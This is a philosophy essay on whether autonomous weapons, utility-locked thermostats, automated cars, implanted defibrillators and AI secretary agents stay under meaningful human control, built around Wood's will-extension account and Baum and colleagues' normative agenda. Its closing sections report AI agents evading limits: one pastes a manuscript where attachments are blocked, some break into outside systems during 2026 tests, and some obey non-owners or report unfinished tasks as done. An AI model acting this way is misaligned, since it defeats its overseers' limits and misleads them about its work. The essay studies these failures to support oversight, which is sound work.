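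Deferring to a reliable machine may still be wrong. Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that people who make decisions owe a duty of consideration to those the decisions affect, and that using automated systems sometimes violates it. They treat this as a weighty reason against opaque systems. If they are right, a person on a target list could complain that nobody considered her case, even if the list was very accurate. But the argument also counts against Wood's soldier, who has thought about D-14 in general but has not considered any of the people in it individually, and nobody will do so after launch.

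### Deferring about the limits

Wood exaggerates the contrast between the two systems by comparing a careful deployer with a careless analyst, since a deployer can be careless too. Suppose a planning program recommends sending the weapon to D-14 at two in the morning and estimates that there will be 0.2 bulldozers in the square. If the soldier accepts the plan without reading it, she launches a weapon that nobody can override, having made hardly any of the choices that were supposed to give her control over it.

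| Person | Takes part in each strike? | Has made the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier who studies D-14 and chooses the place, time and targets | No | Yes |
| Soldier who accepts a program's plan unread | No | Hardly |
| Analyst who examines the evidence for each recommendation | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst who approves every recommendation unread | Yes | No |

Wood considers a related objection. A senior officer may want certain kinds of strikes, set a targeting program's parameters accordingly and order her analysts to act on its recommendations. She seems to be doing the same thing as a soldier who sets the limits for a weapon. Wood replies that the two cases differ in kind, because the soldier has to think through the whole engagement in advance, whereas with decision support people become involved only after the machine has produced a recommendation.

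This reply describes the analysts but not the officer, who was involved beforehand. Lavender, a program that Israeli forces used in Gaza to recommend targets, may be a real case of commanders deciding in advance. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders made the most important decision when they set the confidence level the program had to meet, and Lavender extended their will even if an analyst below them merely approved its results. The commanders would then be responsible for that threshold, whether or not it was defensible.

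The same system can extend one person's will while another person offloads hers onto it, so the distinction classifies uses better than systems. Wood is inconsistent about this. He writes that off-the-loop systems are "inherently subject to meaningful human control" because they can extend their users' wills. Yet he also accepts that not every decision support system is will-offloading, and says that any system becomes so if people defer to it enough. The soldier who accepts a plan without reading it shows that this last claim is right and that "inherently" is too strong.

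There are more than two kinds of use. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, describes agency as distributed between humans and machines along a spectrum, and across several places and connected systems. This seems closer to how a modern attack works. One person may choose the square, a program the hour, another person the weapon, and another program the individual vehicles. It would be hard to describe the whole attack as either extending or offloading somebody's will, though one can still ask which of these each choice did.

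### "Destroy all threats"

A deployer can also make her own decision but leave almost everything in it open. Suppose the soldier orders the weapon to destroy all threats in D-14. Something in the weapon's program now has to determine what counts as a threat. The weapon might still seem to extend her will, as it did when she named armored vehicles, because she hasn't deferred to a recommendation and she wants the threats destroyed.

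One way to see how much an order leaves open is to ask two experienced officers to mark, separately, which of the same forty vehicles it covers. With "every armored vehicle", they might disagree about one. With "all threats", they might disagree about fifteen, including a truck that could be carrying ammunition and a parked bus with somebody inside who seems to be watching the road. The order doesn't settle those fifteen cases, so if a weapon is given that order, its program will determine which of them count as threats.

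A narrow order can also leave out something important. An order to attack "every armored vehicle" literally includes armored ambulances, which soldiers would know to spare but an autonomous weapon might attack.

Wood's competence condition can deal with many broad orders, since a soldier who doesn't know what the program treats as a threat can't foresee what it will strike. But she might learn this by studying the program. If she finds that it treats a vehicle as a threat only when the vehicle fires, she has in effect given a narrow order to strike vehicles that fire. The case is harder if she knows only that the program's choices matched those of an expert panel 95% of the time in tests. She can then predict roughly how many vehicles it will strike and how often the panel would object, but she can't say what makes something a target.

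The same is partly true of a program that recognizes tanks, because nobody wrote down the pattern it learned. But engineers can check whether something is a tank, so they can count the program's mistakes. People disagree about what counts as a threat even when they have all the facts. If a program that recognizes threats scores 95%, that score measures how often it agrees with a particular panel, and a soldier who relies on it has adopted the panel's judgment without knowing what that judgment was. Whatever the program's score, she should have to say in advance what kinds of objects she means to attack, in terms that other people could apply, because otherwise she has barely decided what to attack.

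### Does extending the will explain control?

Wood says that a machine is under a person's meaningful control if it extends her will. This explains control only if we can tell whether a machine extends someone's will without first knowing whether she controls it.

The idea of extending a person's will seems to include control already. Suppose a soldier picks up a weapon she knows nothing about, wants the tanks in D-14 destroyed and presses a button. By luck, the weapon destroys exactly those tanks. It has done what she wanted, but Wood wouldn't say that it extended her will, because she wasn't competent to use it. She lacked the knowledge to bring about this result reliably, which is very close to saying that she lacked control. The competence condition therefore provides most of the explanation.

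The philosopher Hunter Gentry offers a possible solution in *Extended Control Systems*, arguing that artifacts can implement control and that humans and artifacts can together form extended control systems. If so, a weapon might extend a soldier's will because the two form one such system. This would be a fact about how they are connected rather than another way of saying that she is in control. But once the weapon is off the loop, she can no longer guide it. Whether the two still form one system at that point is close to the question Wood and his critics dispute, so Wood would need a separate argument that they do.

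The distinction is more useful for finding where in a chain of people and programs somebody made a decision. Someone investigating whether anyone controlled the attack on D-14 could ask who chose the square, what that person knew about the weapon, and whether she would have rejected the plan if the estimate had been three bulldozers instead of 0.2. The investigator could not answer any of these questions from a log showing that a human approved every strike.

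## Heating networks, vehicles, medical devices and AI agents

The questions an investigator might ask about the attack on D-14 also apply to civilian devices. Wood expects his arguments to hold for such devices "subject to modifications". He reasons that war is at least as risky as healthcare or transport, so a way of controlling AI that is acceptable in war should be acceptable in those fields too.

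Another difference is the number of people involved. In Wood's examples, one soldier chooses the weapon, sets its limits, understands it and launches it. Outside the armed forces, several people usually share this work. It therefore helps to ask five questions about any device: who chose to use it, who set its limits, who understood it, who could intervene, and who bore the risk.

### A thermostat that somebody else locked

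On August 30, 2022, temperatures around Denver rose above 90°F (32°C). Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's house and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy could not adjust their thermostats for hours. Some reported 88°F indoors. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in the city of Pueblo, along with the heat and heavy use of air conditioners.

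These customers had joined Xcel's AC Rewards program, which paid them $100 for joining and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could adjust their thermostats when demand for electricity was high. Customers can normally override the adjustment, but Boston 25 News (2022) reports that they can't in rare system emergencies, and this was the first such emergency in the program's six years. Xcel had about 1.3 million customers in Colorado, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022), so the lock affected fewer than 2% of them.

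This case resembles Wood's office thermostat, which he can change only early in the morning. But Wood chose the temperature his thermostat holds, while Xcel chose the temperature for the Colorado thermostats. By Wood's criteria, the Colorado thermostats were under human control all afternoon, because Xcel knew what they would do, decided to adjust them and set the limits. Xcel, not Talarico, had that control, so saying that a device is under human control does not specify who controls it.

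Xcel could reply that its customers exercised control when they joined. A careful customer in Minnesota in 2019 could have learned from Xcel Energy's terms that the company would usually intervene between 3 and 7 p.m. in summer, either switching the air conditioner off for perhaps 15 minutes at a time or raising the set point by a couple of degrees. There had never been more than ten of these events in a season, and customers could opt out of most of them. They couldn't opt out of mandatory events, but Xcel could call those only after the authorities responsible for the grid declared that it could no longer meet expected demand.

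A customer who had read those terms would be in much the same position as the owner of a dial that locks at eight. She could have decided that $25 a year was worth a few hot afternoons. Talarico didn't know that Xcel could lock the thermostat, so he didn't meet Wood's competence condition. Xcel's advertising can't have helped customers like him, since the company promises "complete control" and the right to opt out of any event at any time on one enrollment page.

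But even the careful customer controls very little during an emergency. Her agreement to let somebody else set the temperature may make the lock fair, but she still isn't the one deciding. In Minnesota she might not even have owned the thermostat, because Xcel gave some customers a free one but owned and operated it for the first two years.

There was a good reason to withhold the override. When South Dakota's utility regulator asked whether every customer could opt out at the same time, Xcel Energy answered in *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019) that they could in ordinary events but not in mandatory ones. One household opting out makes no noticeable difference to the grid, but if they all do, the program achieves nothing. O'Connor (2026) explains to Colorado's legislators in *Electricity Demand Response* that supply and demand must always match. In an emergency, utilities may have to impose rolling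 blackouts, which cut off one area after another, and people who never joined the program would then lose power too. In the override test, a mistaken override would have mostly harmed people other than the person at the thermostat.

### When the law counts a driver as being in control

Road traffic law has dealt with the same question for longer. Two treaties, from 1949 and 1968, require that drivers "at all times be able to control their vehicles". *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) describes how this rule worried European governments once cars began to steer and brake by themselves. Part of the trouble was that people understand the word "control" differently. On hearing that a computer "controls" a car, an engineer may picture sensors and actuators, a lawyer may picture a grant of authority like the one an employer gives an agent, and the public may think of runaway cars.

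States settled the matter by amending the 1968 treaty. Under the amendment, which a United Nations committee agreed on in 2014, drivers are able to control a car that partly drives itself if they can override the system or switch it off. This is a clear demand for an override, but as Smith points out, it requires only the ability to intervene. A driver who never intervenes still counts as being in control, like Frankfurt's coasting driver.

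An equally important exception in the amendment is that a system that complies with international vehicle regulations doesn't have to allow an override. Smith finds the general rule surprising because it gives drivers the authority to disable equipment that may be there for safety, which could harm pedestrians and other drivers. Most cars have no device that limits their speed or prevents a drunk driver from starting them, although such devices would save many lives, would rarely fail, and would cause a tragedy even more rarely. In a Canadian case that Smith cites, a truck driver argued that a compulsory speed limiter put him in danger in some situations. The court accepted this but upheld the requirement.

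A newer amendment, which took effect in 2022, goes much further. Its text, given in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), defines an automated driving system as one that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control includes steering, adjusting speed, watching the road, responding to traffic and planning maneuvers, but not choosing where to go. In a memorandum to Parliament, the UK government (2021) explains that the treaty still requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but the law deems this requirement satisfied while a system that meets the applicable technical rules and national legislation is driving. The United Nations text limits this effect to countries that have such rules.

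States have accepted cars that no driver can override, and they rely on rules made beforehand. The word "deemed" suggests they decided that a car which complies with the rules may do without a driver, not that somebody controls it through earlier choices. This is closer to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that safety measures reduce the need for control without supplying it than to Wood's view.

The passenger would be a poor fit for the role of deployer in any case. She picks the car and the destination but probably knows nothing about how the car recognizes a cyclist. Engineers and regulators know more, but they aren't there when the car sets off. If Wood's criteria apply here, they apply to a company and a government department together.

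### A defibrillator in the chest

Some people with heart disease have an implanted defibrillator, a small device with a wire into the heart. It measures the heart rate continuously. If the rate stays above a threshold for long enough and the program classifies the rhythm as dangerous, the device may first try a short burst of rapid pacing, which many patients don't notice. If that fails, it gives a shock that can save the patient's life but is usually very painful.

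A cardiologist sets an implanted defibrillator's threshold, waiting time and order of treatments. The patient agrees to the implant but can't normally stop a shock, and loses consciousness within seconds in the most dangerous rhythms. Other people have a limited override. A clinician can reprogram the device or turn off its shocks, and on most models a magnet held over the chest suspends them while it stays there.

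The device makes mistakes, for instance when a patient's heart races harmlessly during exercise. In MADIT-RIT, a 1,500-patient trial published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues measured how many of these mistakes better settings could prevent. With conventional settings, treatment began at 170 beats per minute, and about 20% of patients received at least one unnecessary treatment, either pacing or a shock, over an average of 1.4 years. With a threshold of 200, about 4% did, and fewer patients in this group died.

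This is better evidence for Wood than any of his own examples. Entering one number in a clinic months earlier prevented about four-fifths of the errors without anyone watching or intervening. But the cardiologist has two advantages that the commander who sends an anti-tank weapon into an unfamiliar valley lacks. She could choose the number well because researchers had tried the alternatives on hundreds of other patients, and she can read the device's record at the next check-up and change the setting.

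| Device | Who chose to use it? | Who set its limits? | Who understood it? | Who could intervene? | Who bore the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked thermostat in Colorado | The household, by joining | Xcel | Xcel, and customers who knew the terms | Xcel | The household |
| Fully automated car | The passenger | Manufacturer and regulators | Mainly the engineers | Depends on the car | The passenger and other road users |
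| Implanted defibrillator | Patient and cardiologist | The cardiologist | Cardiologist and manufacturer | A clinician, or somebody with a magnet | The patient |

The defibrillator fits Wood's account best, and it is also the only one of the three where someone who understands the device sets it for a particular user.

### The secretary agent

AI agents are programs that pursue goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, instead of only answering questions. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group who uses one as a secretary. It sorts her mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, so if she approved each one, she would be doing the secretary's job herself.

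Some of its mistakes would also become visible only after several decisions. It might reasonably decline a meeting with a student because the slot is taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals would go to them, even though the group leader considers mentoring one of her main duties. It might also forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague with a good reason to see it. After it had done this half a dozen times, confidential work would be circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

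Baum and colleagues therefore want her to do much of the overseeing before the agent starts, by writing what they call a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content:

- **Purposes:** what the agent should pursue, and what comes first when two aims conflict.
- **Authorization boundaries:** which actions, tools, data and people are off limits. It might be allowed to turn down journalists but not to send out manuscripts.
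- **Considerations:** the values and commitments, such as mentoring, that it should weigh when no rule settles a case.
- **Escalation triggers:** the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her, for instance when it is uncertain or when its refusals start to form a pattern.

A human secretary would pick up much of this from training and conversation. Baum and colleagues want the group leader's distal reasons written down because an agent can't be relied on to do the same. Many of these reasons come from her roles. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as a member of a university she must follow its confidentiality rules. But her roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. Almost every default also has exceptions. The agent may normally decline an unknown journalist, but not one who turns out to be an old collaborator.

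She can't foresee all of this, so the agenda has to change. Baum and colleagues describe a cycle in which she specifies the agenda, the agent acts, and she inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round. She may realize from the neglected students that she cares more about mentoring than she had written down.

How she inspects the agent's work makes a large difference. Suppose the agent handles 1,600 items in a week, including six forwarded manuscripts, and she reads a random 5% of the items. The chance that she sees any of the six is only about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A list of every document that left the group would show her all six in a minute. Baum and colleagues require records in which people can see patterns, and warn against a system that produces a million justifications nobody can read.

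The cycle lets the group leader correct a bad setting, much as the owner of the locked thermostat can the next morning. This works for the students, who can have their meetings next week, but not for the manuscripts, which she can't get back.

Baum and colleagues present the agenda as a complement to intervention, and the escalation triggers determine when a person steps in. They agree with Wood that much of the important control comes before the action, but they don't defend agents that nobody can stop.

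### Who answers when the agent gets it wrong

Four things can go wrong in the cycle. The examples here apply them to the secretary.

| Failure | What happens | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | It never mentions students | The group leader |
| Translation | The software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can follow | It reduces "weigh mentoring heavily" to a fixed quota | The provider |
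| Compliance | The agent doesn't keep to the agenda while it acts | It sends a manuscript despite the rule | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly checks what the agent did | The weekly review never takes place | The group leader, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

In the harder case, nothing on this list went wrong. The agenda was sound and the group leader inspected conscientiously, but a confidential draft still reached the wrong person in a way nobody could have foreseen. On many theories, nobody would be responsible. Baum and colleagues argue that the group leader is still *answerable*. They take the idea of strict moral answerability from earlier work by Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors. It is called strict, as some offenses are in law, because it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

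Being answerable means owing other people an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. The group leader might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it. She might offer an excuse by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She might also show that the agent didn't cause the harm, or that her role didn't require her to prevent it. If she can do none of these, she may have to apologize, and blame may then be fair. The collaborator whose draft got out is entitled to ask for an explanation, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent sent it.

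David Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, objects that a person can answer for something only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody had that opportunity when the draft went out. Kiener replies that the person had an earlier opportunity, because she could take precautions against this *type* of harm, and taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons.

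That reply seems right about what she owes the collaborator. It doesn't show that she controlled what the agent did, since she would owe the same explanation for a harm she could not have prevented. Her answerability also doesn't excuse the provider. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for one person leaves less for another, so she and the provider may both owe a full account of the same harm.

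They also consider whether all this depends too much on luck. Two group leaders might write the same agenda with the same care, and only one of them might face a case it doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains, but they say it now affects whether the agenda covers the cases that come up, rather than whether the agent happens to act well. Both leaders are equally answerable, and the unlucky one can offer an excuse. This is fair in principle, but people rarely demand explanations when nothing has gone wrong, so the unlucky leader will have to give nearly all of them.

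The agenda may also create an illusion of control. A company could write a good document, hold its reviews on schedule and change nothing about what its agents do. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework can't prevent this, but they think it makes the pretense easier to recognize, because a real agenda gives reasons and a real inspection tracks patterns across many actions. That helps only if someone checks, and a company that is pretending has little reason to invite scrutiny.

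### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Baum and colleagues quote it, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organizations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence.

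One professor's secretary agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would. Baum and colleagues argue that their framework is compatible with Article 14, partly because its escalation triggers bring a person back in. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves some flexibility. But a high-risk agent that nobody could interrupt would be hard to reconcile with the article, however good its agenda was. The Act requires more here than Wood does, though it doesn't cover military systems.

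An amending law has postponed the EU's obligations for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Devices that change while in use

Wood's exclusion of systems that learn in the field follows from his requirement that a deployer foresee what the device will do. Her knowledge comes from tests and past use. If the device then changes its own rules, those tests describe an earlier version. The limits she set may no longer suit the device, and she has no way of noticing.

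Taken literally, the exclusion covers too much. Wood's smart thermostat may keep learning how warm its owner feels, but it can only heat or cool one office, and he will notice within the hour if it gets the temperature wrong. The important factor is how much harm a change can do before somebody detects it. A weapon that changes its criteria for identifying tanks in mid-flight could do a great deal of harm before anyone notices.

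In another way the exclusion may cover too little. Developers usually fix an AI model's parameters before they release it, so strictly speaking the model doesn't learn in use. But many agents keep notes from one task to the next and read messages from strangers. The secretary may treat students differently on Friday than on Monday because of something it wrote down on Wednesday. When the group leader revises the agenda after an inspection, she decides what to change. The agent's own notes can also change how it behaves without her deciding anything, and she will find such a change only if she inspects the notes as well.

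### Limits the system can't get around

Agents also challenge Wood's assumption that a device's limits hold unless something breaks. Wood never had to state this assumption because a thermostat can't reach its own dial and a drone can't enlarge its fuel tank. But an agent can get past a limit while all its parts work normally.

Suppose the group leader blocks the AI secretary from attaching files to outgoing mail. A collaborator asks for the new results, and the agent pastes the text of the manuscript into its reply. It can do this without any wish to defy her, because the reply serves the purpose she gave it and she blocked only attachments. An agent needs a variety of responses to be useful in unfamiliar situations, which Ashby called requisite variety, and the same variety gives it more ways around a restriction.

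A limit helps to control a system only if the system can't get around it. An instruction in the agenda works only as long as the agent follows it, so the group leader would be safer if the agent had no access to the folder with the manuscripts. That restriction doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. Baum and colleagues want both dispositions trained into the agent and barriers outside it.

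Barriers can also fail. During security tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organizations that the tests were never meant to reach. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its own agents in July, and METR, which evaluates AI models, reported those by OpenAI's agents in August.

Inspection can have the same problem. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Natalie Shapira and others, who attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and others reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. A group leader who relies on the agent's own account of its week may be misled, so she needs logs that the agent can't write or edit.

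Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents can't yet meet the conditions, people should wait to deploy them. Adding a stop button wouldn't solve this problem. If the secretary has set up a task on another company's server, switching the secretary off on the group leader's computer leaves that task running. Anyone who relies on an override has to show that the system can't start anything the button won't stop, just as anyone who relies on limits has to show that the limits hold.
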